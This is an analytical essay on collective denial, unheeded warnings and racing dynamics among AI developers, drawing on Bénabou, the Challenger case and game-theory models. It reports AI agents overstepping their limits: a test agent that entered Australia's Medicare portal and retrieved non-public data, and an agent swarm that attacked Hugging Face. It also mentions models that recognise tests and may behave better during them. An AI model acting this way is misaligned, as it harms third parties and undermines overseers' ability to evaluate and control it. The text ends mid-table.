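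At the end of the project, work is worth θ<sub>H</sub> if the news was good and a smaller amount, θ<sub>L</sub>, if it was bad. A share α of each person's payoff depends on his own work, and the rest on the average of his colleagues' work. While they wait, people enjoy or dread what they expect to happen, and s measures how much this affects them. Ignoring bad news makes the wait more pleasant, but it leads people to work on something that isn't worth the effort.

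In Bénabou's model, denial spreads when colleagues who ignore bad news do damage that everyone shares. The more of them there are, the more a realist has to fear, and the more tempting it is to join them. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Denial doesn't spread when colleagues who ignore the news still do some good, such as bank staff who go on issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. Their optimism makes the news less frightening for everyone else, and so easier to face.

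His central condition is

(1 − q)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>)

The left side measures how much less convincing hope is in a group that always ignores bad news. Bénabou assumes that people know their own habits, so members of such a group can't take the absence of bad news as a good sign and must rely on the original odds. The right side is the damage a lone realist expects from his colleagues' mistakes. When the right side is larger, ignoring bad news brings more relief if everyone else ignores it too. For some values of s, the same group could then settle into either realism or denial.

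Suppose good news has a probability of 0.8, and work is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad. A quarter of each person's payoff depends on his own work, and working lowers his payoff by 1. Suppose also that s is 0.3, ignoring the news takes no effort, and people care as much about later payoffs as earlier ones. The left side of the condition is then 0.2 × 20, or 4, which is less than the right side, 0.75 × 10, or 7.5, so the condition holds.

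When the bad news arrives, someone who ignores it and carries on loses 3.5, made up of 1 for the effort and 2.5 for his own share of the damage.

| What his colleagues do | Cost of ignoring the news | Emotional gain from ignoring it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news | 3.5 | 3.0 | Face it |
| Ignore the news | 3.5 | 4.05 | Ignore it |

If his colleagues face the news, they stop work and he has nothing to dread. Ignoring it would give him a false expectation of 10, and the pleasure of that is worth 3. If his colleagues ignore the news and he faces it, he expects damage of 7.5 from their work, and the dread is as bad as losing another 2.25. If he ignores it too, he sees an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of −10, so he expects 6, and the pleasure of that hope is worth 1.8. The difference between the dread and the hope is 4.05.

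Both rows describe the same people and project. When everyone ignores the news, each person ends up 9.2 worse off than if everyone had faced it, even counting the pleasure of hoping.

Worse news can end a group's denial. If work after bad news were worth −18 instead of −10, someone who ignored the news would lose 5.5 and gain about 5.4 in relief, so even a person surrounded by deniers would do better to face it. But Bénabou shows that when people's outcomes depend closely enough on one another, or success looked likely enough to begin with, worse news drives a realistic group into denial. Someone who tries to rouse a company by making a warning more frightening therefore can't be sure whether it will end denial or cause it.

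Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures with complex new technologies, a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, especially if the people involved can't easily leave. That describes an AI company reasonably well, particularly one whose staff are waiting for their shares. His mathematical model is better developed than the evidence for it, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. Some of the better evidence he cites comes from Cheng and colleagues, who studied managers who packaged mortgages into securities. These managers were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house for themselves at the peak of the American property bubble. They apparently believed in what they were selling, though the finding doesn't show that they got that belief from one another.

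### Reporting to a manager

When Bénabou adds a hierarchy to the model, denial spreads mostly from managers to their staff. Staff can lose their jobs if their manager loses touch with reality, but an over-optimistic worker does the manager little harm. Staff therefore have a much stronger motive to adopt the manager's view than the manager has to adopt theirs.

He also explains why a group in denial may not thank the person who reminds it of the bad news. He calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The same people, asked before any news arrived, would have agreed to protect dissenters, because on average they lose by deluding themselves. (The section "Governance that does not depend on leaders being convinced" covers legal protection for whistleblowers.)

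Bad news also travels slowly in organisations where nobody is deluded. In *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, their research on troubled software projects, Keil, Smith and colleagues observe that senior managers often take weeks, months or even years to fully learn what has gone wrong, because people are reluctant to tell them.

Leaders sometimes fail to act even when a subordinate tells them bad news. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey named this the deaf effect in 2001, after auditors of software projects said they had reported serious problems and their organisations had done nothing. Keil and Robey didn't try to explain the effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) tested one explanation by having participants play a decision-maker who receives bad news from an auditor. Participants found the report more relevant when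 the auditor seemed more credible, and those who found it more relevant were more willing to abandon the failing plan. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed.

*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a second experiment, with 105 undergraduates. Each played a project leader who had just heard that the project had serious problems, while senior management was pressing for it to go live. The students could launch the system or delay it for more testing. Cuellar varied how credible the person reporting the problems was and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both factors, along with the students' own sense of the risk, affected how relevant they thought the report was. Students who were more comfortable with risk were more inclined to launch.

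*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) found that decision-makers were more likely to ignore a report if they overestimated their own control over events or thought the setting was highly political. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) found that men saw less risk than women in such situations and were more willing to take risks, which made them more likely to ignore bad news.

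It is reasonable to pay less attention to someone who isn't credible, so these findings don't prove that managers are foolish. But it is a mistake to judge credibility by something irrelevant, such as the gender of the person reporting the problem. The students had no careers or investors to think about and no memory of earlier false alarms. A real project leader has all of these, which could make her more likely than the students to ignore warnings, or better at judging them.

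Many companies publish forecasts of their own earnings and find out within months how wrong they were. In *Making the Same Mistake All Over Again* (2015), Guoli Chen, Craig Crossland and Shuqing Luo found that companies with overconfident chief executives improved their forecasts less after such errors than other companies did.

Earnings forecasts suit a study like this because the company makes the prediction itself and the result is soon hard to dispute. If overconfident chief executives are slow to learn even from their own forecasting errors, they will probably learn less from a colleague's worry about something that hasn't happened. The main weakness is in identifying who is overconfident. Researchers can't usually give chief executives a personality test, so they often infer overconfidence from behaviour, such as holding on to stock options that a cautious person would have cashed in.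 But a chief executive who does this may just know that the company is doing well. Overconfident chief executives may also run companies that are harder to forecast.

### The Challenger launch

The experiments are about a single report, but people can also get used to a danger over years. The best-known account is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas leak through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

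The evening before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately, then withdrew the advice.

Diane Vaughan concluded from the records of the 1986 Challenger disaster that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people believed they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals in the booster rockets at all. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they studied it, decided that the seals had enough margin and approved the next flight. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers and managers repeatedly widened their limits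 for acceptable damage to include it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. No single step was large enough to alarm anyone, and by 1986 an engineer who wanted to stop a launch had to explain why it was different from the ones he had already approved.

She also describes how each level of NASA's review received a shorter version of the information than the level below, so the people at the top tended to see a conclusion without the doubts about it.

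The main criticism of Vaughan is that she is too easy on the managers. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued that she blames culture for what was an exercise of power. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure of the seals could kill people, so he plainly hadn't come to see the danger as normal. The evening before the launch, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly was overruled by people who outranked him and whose main customer wanted to launch.

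Vaughan's explanation works well for the years when engineers themselves approved flights with damaged seals, but less well for the last evening, when they objected and their managers overruled them. Teaching people to notice danger would not prevent a repeat of that evening, because the engineers had already noticed it and couldn't stop the launch. Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the investigators again blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking", a finding Bénabou quotes at the start of his paper.

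Normalisation is also much easier to recognise after an accident. Engineers should relax a standard if experience shows that it was too strict, and most of the anomalies they accept never hurt anyone. But if they relax a limit every time a result exceeds it, the limit has no effect.

AI companies may be getting used to problems in the same way. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told Axios that AI models that can detect when someone is testing them once seemed like science fiction, but that working with them had become routine, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). This is worrying because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. But people can get used to a problem without deciding that it is safe. Showing normalisation of deviance would require evidence that a company once applied a standard and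 later loosened it to fit what its models were doing.

### Someone else's task

An engineer can see a danger and still do nothing because dealing with it is another department's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. They asked about guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might do harm. Many didn't think that answering such questions was their responsibility or within their power.

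Widder and Nafus trace this to the way people build software. Engineers divide a large system into modules so that each can work on one part without understanding the rest, and they build new products largely from parts that other people have made. This is very efficient, but it also divides responsibility. If one company makes a face recognition program and another builds it into a security camera, the first can say, perhaps truthfully, that it doesn't know what customers will do with the program, and the second that it doesn't know how the program works. The engineers in the study often thought of ethical questions as work for the previous or next person in the chain, or left them to colleagues of lower status.

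Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews can show how this reasoning works but not how common it is. The reasoning is often sound. A company that makes bolts can't inspect every bridge, and its customers wouldn't want it to. The danger comes from questions that everyone in the chain believes someone else has answered. Widder and Nafus therefore suggest that engineers start with what they can see from their own position, and with the people just before and after them in the chain to whom they owe something, rather than try to foresee everything.

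A frontier developer contains a chain of this kind within one building. Some researchers make the models more capable, others try to make them safe, and a third group decides what to tell the public. Coxon belonged to the first group and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In his resignation posts, as translated in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (2026), he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway. That is probably easiest for people whose job titles don't mention safety.

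### Letters and resignations at AI companies

Jan Leike co-led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He had therefore raised the matter inside the company before he told the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. Later that month, it set up a board committee on safety that included Altman, and Leike joined Anthropic.

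The deaf-effect experiments suggest that OpenAI's leaders were likely to listen to Leike, because he was highly credible and his job was to report this kind of problem. They may have listened but disagreed with him about how to divide the computing power. His posts give only his side of those conversations.

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which dealt more with how risks are reported than with the risks themselves. It asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other methods have failed. Six of the signatories withheld their names, including all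 four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline. Shortly before the letter was published, after journalists reported on its exit agreements, OpenAI had told former employees that it wouldn't hold them to promises not to criticise it.

By July 2026, many more employees were willing to speak. More than 1,000 staff at major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition for a mechanism to slow development, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. This time nobody could say that the warning had failed to reach the top. But an endorsement is not a change in plans, spending or rules. (The section "Why leaders who accept a warning may still not act" covers what the chief executives did about the idea.)

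The growth from 13 signatures to more than 1,000 is roughly what we would expect if employees had been keeping quiet because their colleagues were. Each new signature makes it safer for the next person to sign, so a group that has been silent can start speaking out quickly. But other things also changed between the two letters, including the AI models, and some of the people who signed in 2026 may not have been worried in 2024.

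Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, about two months after the petition. He announced it on X, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately answered a request for comment.

His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Fortune's headline refers to what he saw in three years at "the lab", but he had divided those years between two companies and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what would happen as the pressure to win increased. He left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had no financial reason to praise the company. That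 makes it easier to believe he was sincere, but four months is a short time to judge how a company handles bad news.

Coxon also described a filter that works in the opposite direction from NASA's. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* (2026) quotes the English version of his posts, in which he says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but admit their fear in private. If he is right, the people at the top already know the bad news and soften it for everyone else. He named no one, so his claim is hard to check.

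One senior researcher, Evan Hubinger, did speak plainly. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and he replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

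Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are afraid, though Hubinger said so in public. It also makes Bénabou's model harder to apply to Anthropic, because people who delude themselves about a danger don't usually publish estimates of how likely it is. Coxon thought the two companies had different problems. In the Turkish translation, he says that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understand them well and race ahead because they expect nobody else to behave responsibly. Bénabou's model might explain the problem at OpenAI, but it does little to explain the one at Anthropic.

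The resignation had more visible effects outside the companies than inside them. Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. In the first two days, neither Fortune nor Stanciuc reported any change at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The Medicare disclosure

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about a security breach is a less serious matter than human extinction, but it is much better documented. In June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an agent assigned to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. In November, the government released almost 100 pages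 of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to construct a timeline.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
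| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

The first delay may have been innocent, because OpenAI came across the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told the agency, and then it wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

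This is a natural reason, and an engineer with a worrying test result might give it to her manager too. The Australian officials seem to have reasoned the same way. When the agency's head of information security first told its other technology executives, he mentioned only "a potential vulnerability", because his staff hadn't confirmed it yet. His description was accurate, but if everyone in a chain waits to be sure before telling the next person, the news can take three months to reach a prime minister without anyone deciding to hide it.

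More changed after this breach than after either resignation. Kwon apologised at the hearing. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, and that it was checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government set up a task force and began reviewing its own computer systems.

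The breach was more likely than Coxon's warning to get a response because it had already happened, it had an identifiable victim, and Australia's parliament could question the company in public. OpenAI could also fix the problem without falling behind Anthropic. Even so, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Australia is now considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome it. If the law set a deadline, security teams would no longer have to decide for themselves when they knew enough to report an incident.

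## Why leaders who accept a warning may still not act

OpenAI could promise to report security breaches faster without falling behind its competitors. Building its models more slowly would be much harder, even if everyone at the company thought it wise, because Anthropic and Google might not slow down too. By the end of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. They already accepted the warning, so to act on it they needed a reason to expect that slowing down would achieve something.

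### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. In each pair of numbers, the first is how much A values the result and the second is how much B values it.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The investor Gene Munster used the term in September 2026 when he predicted that AI companies would not "measurably back off", according to Asianet Newsable. This can happen even if both companies understand the situation, believe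 the warnings and wish the whole industry would slow down.

Now suppose any company that races faces a penalty of 2. Racing alone is then worth 2, and racing together is worth −1. A does better by slowing down, whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B slows down, and 0 instead of −1 if B races. This assumes that somebody can detect racing and enforce the penalty.

Even without a penalty, the companies might slow down if racing alone were worth only 2. A should then slow down if it expects B to slow down (3 against 2) and race if it expects B to race (1 against 0). If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so A should slow down only if p is more than a half. Two companies with these preferences will therefore slow down if they trust each other and race if they don't.

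Believing a warning can change which of these games a leader is playing. If he thinks a powerful AI system might escape control, he should put a lower value on his company being the only one to build it, perhaps 2 instead of 4. He would then gladly slow down if his rival did too, but he would still race if he expected the rival to race. OpenAI described a similar problem in November 2026, saying it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

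Outside inspectors could help if company A would slow down once it knew that its rival had. They wouldn't help if racing alone were still worth 4 to A, because A would then see its rival's slowdown only as a chance to get ahead.

Unlike the players in the game, real companies can slow down a little, and they choose again every few weeks, so each can respond to the others' last choices. That makes cooperation easier if they can see those choices.

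### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and all understand the danger perfectly. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

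The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity", or how much a team minds if another team wins. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, know this about each other, and have an enmity of 0.4. If the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win only by choosing a level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it on average. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3, so the other team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by overtaking. The leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity, which is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, and the chance of disaster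 is 50%. With an enmity of 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

More competitors can make the race more dangerous too. If enmity is 1, capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, then two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2.

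Knowing a rival's capability also increases the danger. If the two teams knew each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader's safety level would equal its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster would rise from a half to two-thirds. A team that knows its rival is close behind has less room to be careful without losing its lead. Inspectors may therefore do more good by reporting how careful each company is than how capable its models are.

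The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that being safer always makes a team slower. If safer systems also sold better, a careful team would be at less of a disadvantage. But the model shows that people who fully accept a danger, and would die in the disaster themselves, can still choose to run a large risk of it.

### Outsiders, investors and China

Both models count only what the competitors gain and lose. If the race between A and B also left the public 100 worse off, the table of payoffs would not change. Dario Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on people who had no say in building the agents and no share in the profits.

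Investors can also make slowing down costly. Several major AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Some executives have raised expectations that will be hard to meet at a slower pace. In October, Elon Musk said the annual revenue rate of SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to the L.A. Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*. SpaceX took in less than $20 billion last year.

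But investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced that it was delaying its next model, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

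Rivalry with China limits how long American companies think they can wait. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If both are right, American companies could lose their whole lead by taking that extra time while Chinese companies kept going. He therefore wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to negotiate with it about safety. He also wants better protection against companies that copy American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

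*Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) notes that Altman has called for a compact between Washington and Beijing. Neither side sounded keen at first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's response to the proposed slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each of these statements gives the other country a reason to race.

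The Chinese threat may be smaller than Amodei thinks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi believes the American lead is larger and doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier far by themselves. If they depend heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

### Staying in front to be careful

Some leaders keep building AI because they think a careful company should be among the leading ones. Amodei defends this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's example can draw its competitors into a "Race to the Top" on safety. For instance, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

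Amodei thinks setting a good example works best for the leading company but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Thezvi objects that Anthropic draws other companies into the race for superintelligence as well as the one for safety, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set a good example from second place.

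In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, Amodei's reasoning increases enmity, the model's term for how much a team minds its rivals winning. A team that thinks its rivals are careless will mind more, so it will accept more danger to beat them. Jacob Coxon described the mood at Anthropic in much the same way when he resigned. Any company that thinks well of itself can also reason as Amodei does.

Mustafa Suleyman had to defend a similar position in 2023. He had just published *The Coming Wave*, in which he looked for ways of "buying time, slowing down". He was also running Inflection, which was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might, within 18 months, train a model on 10 to 100 times the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether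 he was speeding up the race he was worried about.

Suleyman said that the main danger came from powerful AI spreading to large numbers of people, and that a training run of that size wasn't dangerous in itself. Governments and open-source researchers had such strong incentives to develop these models, he said, that "me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood" that someone would. Taking part also gave him influence, since Inflection was one of seven companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He promised to step back from particular capabilities, such as AI that improves itself, when necessary.

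His claim about the training run has held up reasonably well, because companies have since trained far more capable models without a catastrophe. His point about likelihood doesn't answer Wiblin's question, which was about speed. A model that somebody would have built anyway can still arrive sooner because another company joined the race.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected instead that, with so few companies in the race, a chief executive who was really trying to minimise the risk of extinction would at least try to get the other four or five to slow down before declaring it hopeless. An executive who says that a rival would build the same system anyway is often right about what would happen if his company stopped alone. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so one company dropping out might delay AI by a few months at most. But he may be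 wrong if his decision changes what the others do.

By September 2026, Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division and asking for roughly what the commenter had wanted. "Now's the time for coordination," he told Fortune, meaning that companies should disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman and other chief executives had been discussing safety and the pace of development for years, but that he wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. When asked about Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction, Suleyman called it "not really a helpful frame". A critic could call this pessimism aversion, though Suleyman had told Wiblin in 2023 that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more practical dangers.

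In the same interview, he had expected AI that pursues its own goals to become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years, but it took about three. On 30 November 2026, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that companies should then "stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Amodei similarly says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Such promises have no effect until someone decides that the condition is met, and the people building a model usually believe they can make it safe. Thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out if he were wrong.

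### Amodei's proposal and the answers to it

In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while. OpenAI instead argued that week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", had to determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By September, the two companies' positions were much closer.

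On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

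His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

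Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what anyone else did. That step makes promises easier to verify but doesn't slow anything down, and the steps that would slow the industry depend on other people. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what A and B get when they both slow down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Other executives were less enthusiastic.

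| Leader | Company | Answer in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Agreed, and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | "Dario is right", but research is unlikely to slow |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, and the details need work |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Supported evaluators, but a handful of companies must not control AI |
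| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Each company should ensure safety itself, with independent evaluators |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Markets and existing laws are enough |
| Hock Tan | Broadcom | Long-term demand for AI chips is unchanged |
| George Kurtz | CrowdStrike | The danger already exists, whatever happens to new models |

Altman went furthest, saying that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that this would be well worth it, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Amodei had asked for government help because competition law might forbid companies to coordinate, but that Altman didn't think they needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation. A few days later, Altman told a conference that he was "very confident" that the industry could develop AI safely, and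 that he was disappointed by how people had framed the debate. These statements are compatible, but an employee who heard only the later one might not have guessed that anything needed to change.

Musk agreed with Amodei in three words but then changed the proposal, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's worries, because companies use AI to build better AI before they release it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. In Stanley Cohen's terms, this is interpretive denial, because Musk redefines "slowing down" as something he could do while research continues at the same pace. He has also accepted a warning before without acting on it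 for long. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on powerful new models, and a few months later he launched his own AI company, according to Gizmodo.

Hassabis had recently proposed an industry-wide standards body and presented Amodei's essay as a step in the same direction, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Nadella wanted mechanisms that would make the idea "more than just talk". He also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, and thought both open-source and closed models should be able to thrive.

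Huang, Tan and Kurtz didn't accept that the industry should slow down, so game theory isn't needed to explain why they carried on. Huang, the most emphatic of the three, told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). On 14 September, he took a phone call from President Trump in front of the audience at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump said that calls for a slowdown helped China and his political opponents. Huang replied, "You're right. We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the audience applauded.

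The call isn't clear evidence of what Huang thinks, because he was speaking in public to a president whose government decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China. The audience applauded, but anyone there who agreed with Amodei had just watched a president and one of the industry's most powerful executives reject the idea together, and may have decided to raise it later.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, asked why the companies needed the government when nothing was stopping them from slowing down. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* quotes his suggestion that companies worried about superintelligence could "agree not to build it". The game between A and B is a partial answer, since a company that slows down alone may lose. But Sacks was talking about an agreement, and if Altman is right that companies needn't wait for legislation, they could have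 started negotiating one immediately.

### Whether the answers follow business interests

Many of the answers suited the people who gave them. Nvidia and Broadcom sell chips to companies that are racing, and Huang and Tan saw no reason for the race to slow. CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so it suits Kurtz to say that dangerous models are already loose, and his company's shares rose by nearly 14% that Monday. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, a slowdown could leave Meta permanently behind, and Zuckerberg opposed it. (The section "When doubting a warning is reasonable, and what persuades" covers the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown for the same reason.)

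Musk and Nadella are exceptions. Musk's company is also behind, yet he endorsed the idea, at least in words. Microsoft sells computing power to AI developers, much as Nvidia sells them chips, but Nadella supported evaluators, while Huang saw no need for new rules.

Self-interest is also a suspiciously flexible explanation, because it can fit either position on a slowdown. Frontier developers could oppose one because they would sell less, or support one because it would protect their lead. A fair test would be to write down what each company stands to gain or lose, predict whether it would support a slowdown, and only then look at what its chief executive said.

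A change in a company's position is more informative, because its basic business usually stays the same. OpenAI sold the same kind of product in September as in June, but between those months its agents had attacked another company. That suggests the attack changed some minds, although it also gave OpenAI a new reason to look careful.

### From words to conduct

Several companies did more than talk.

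| Announced in 2026 | Company | Action | Stated reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest model for just over two weeks | Agents had behaved in unintended ways |
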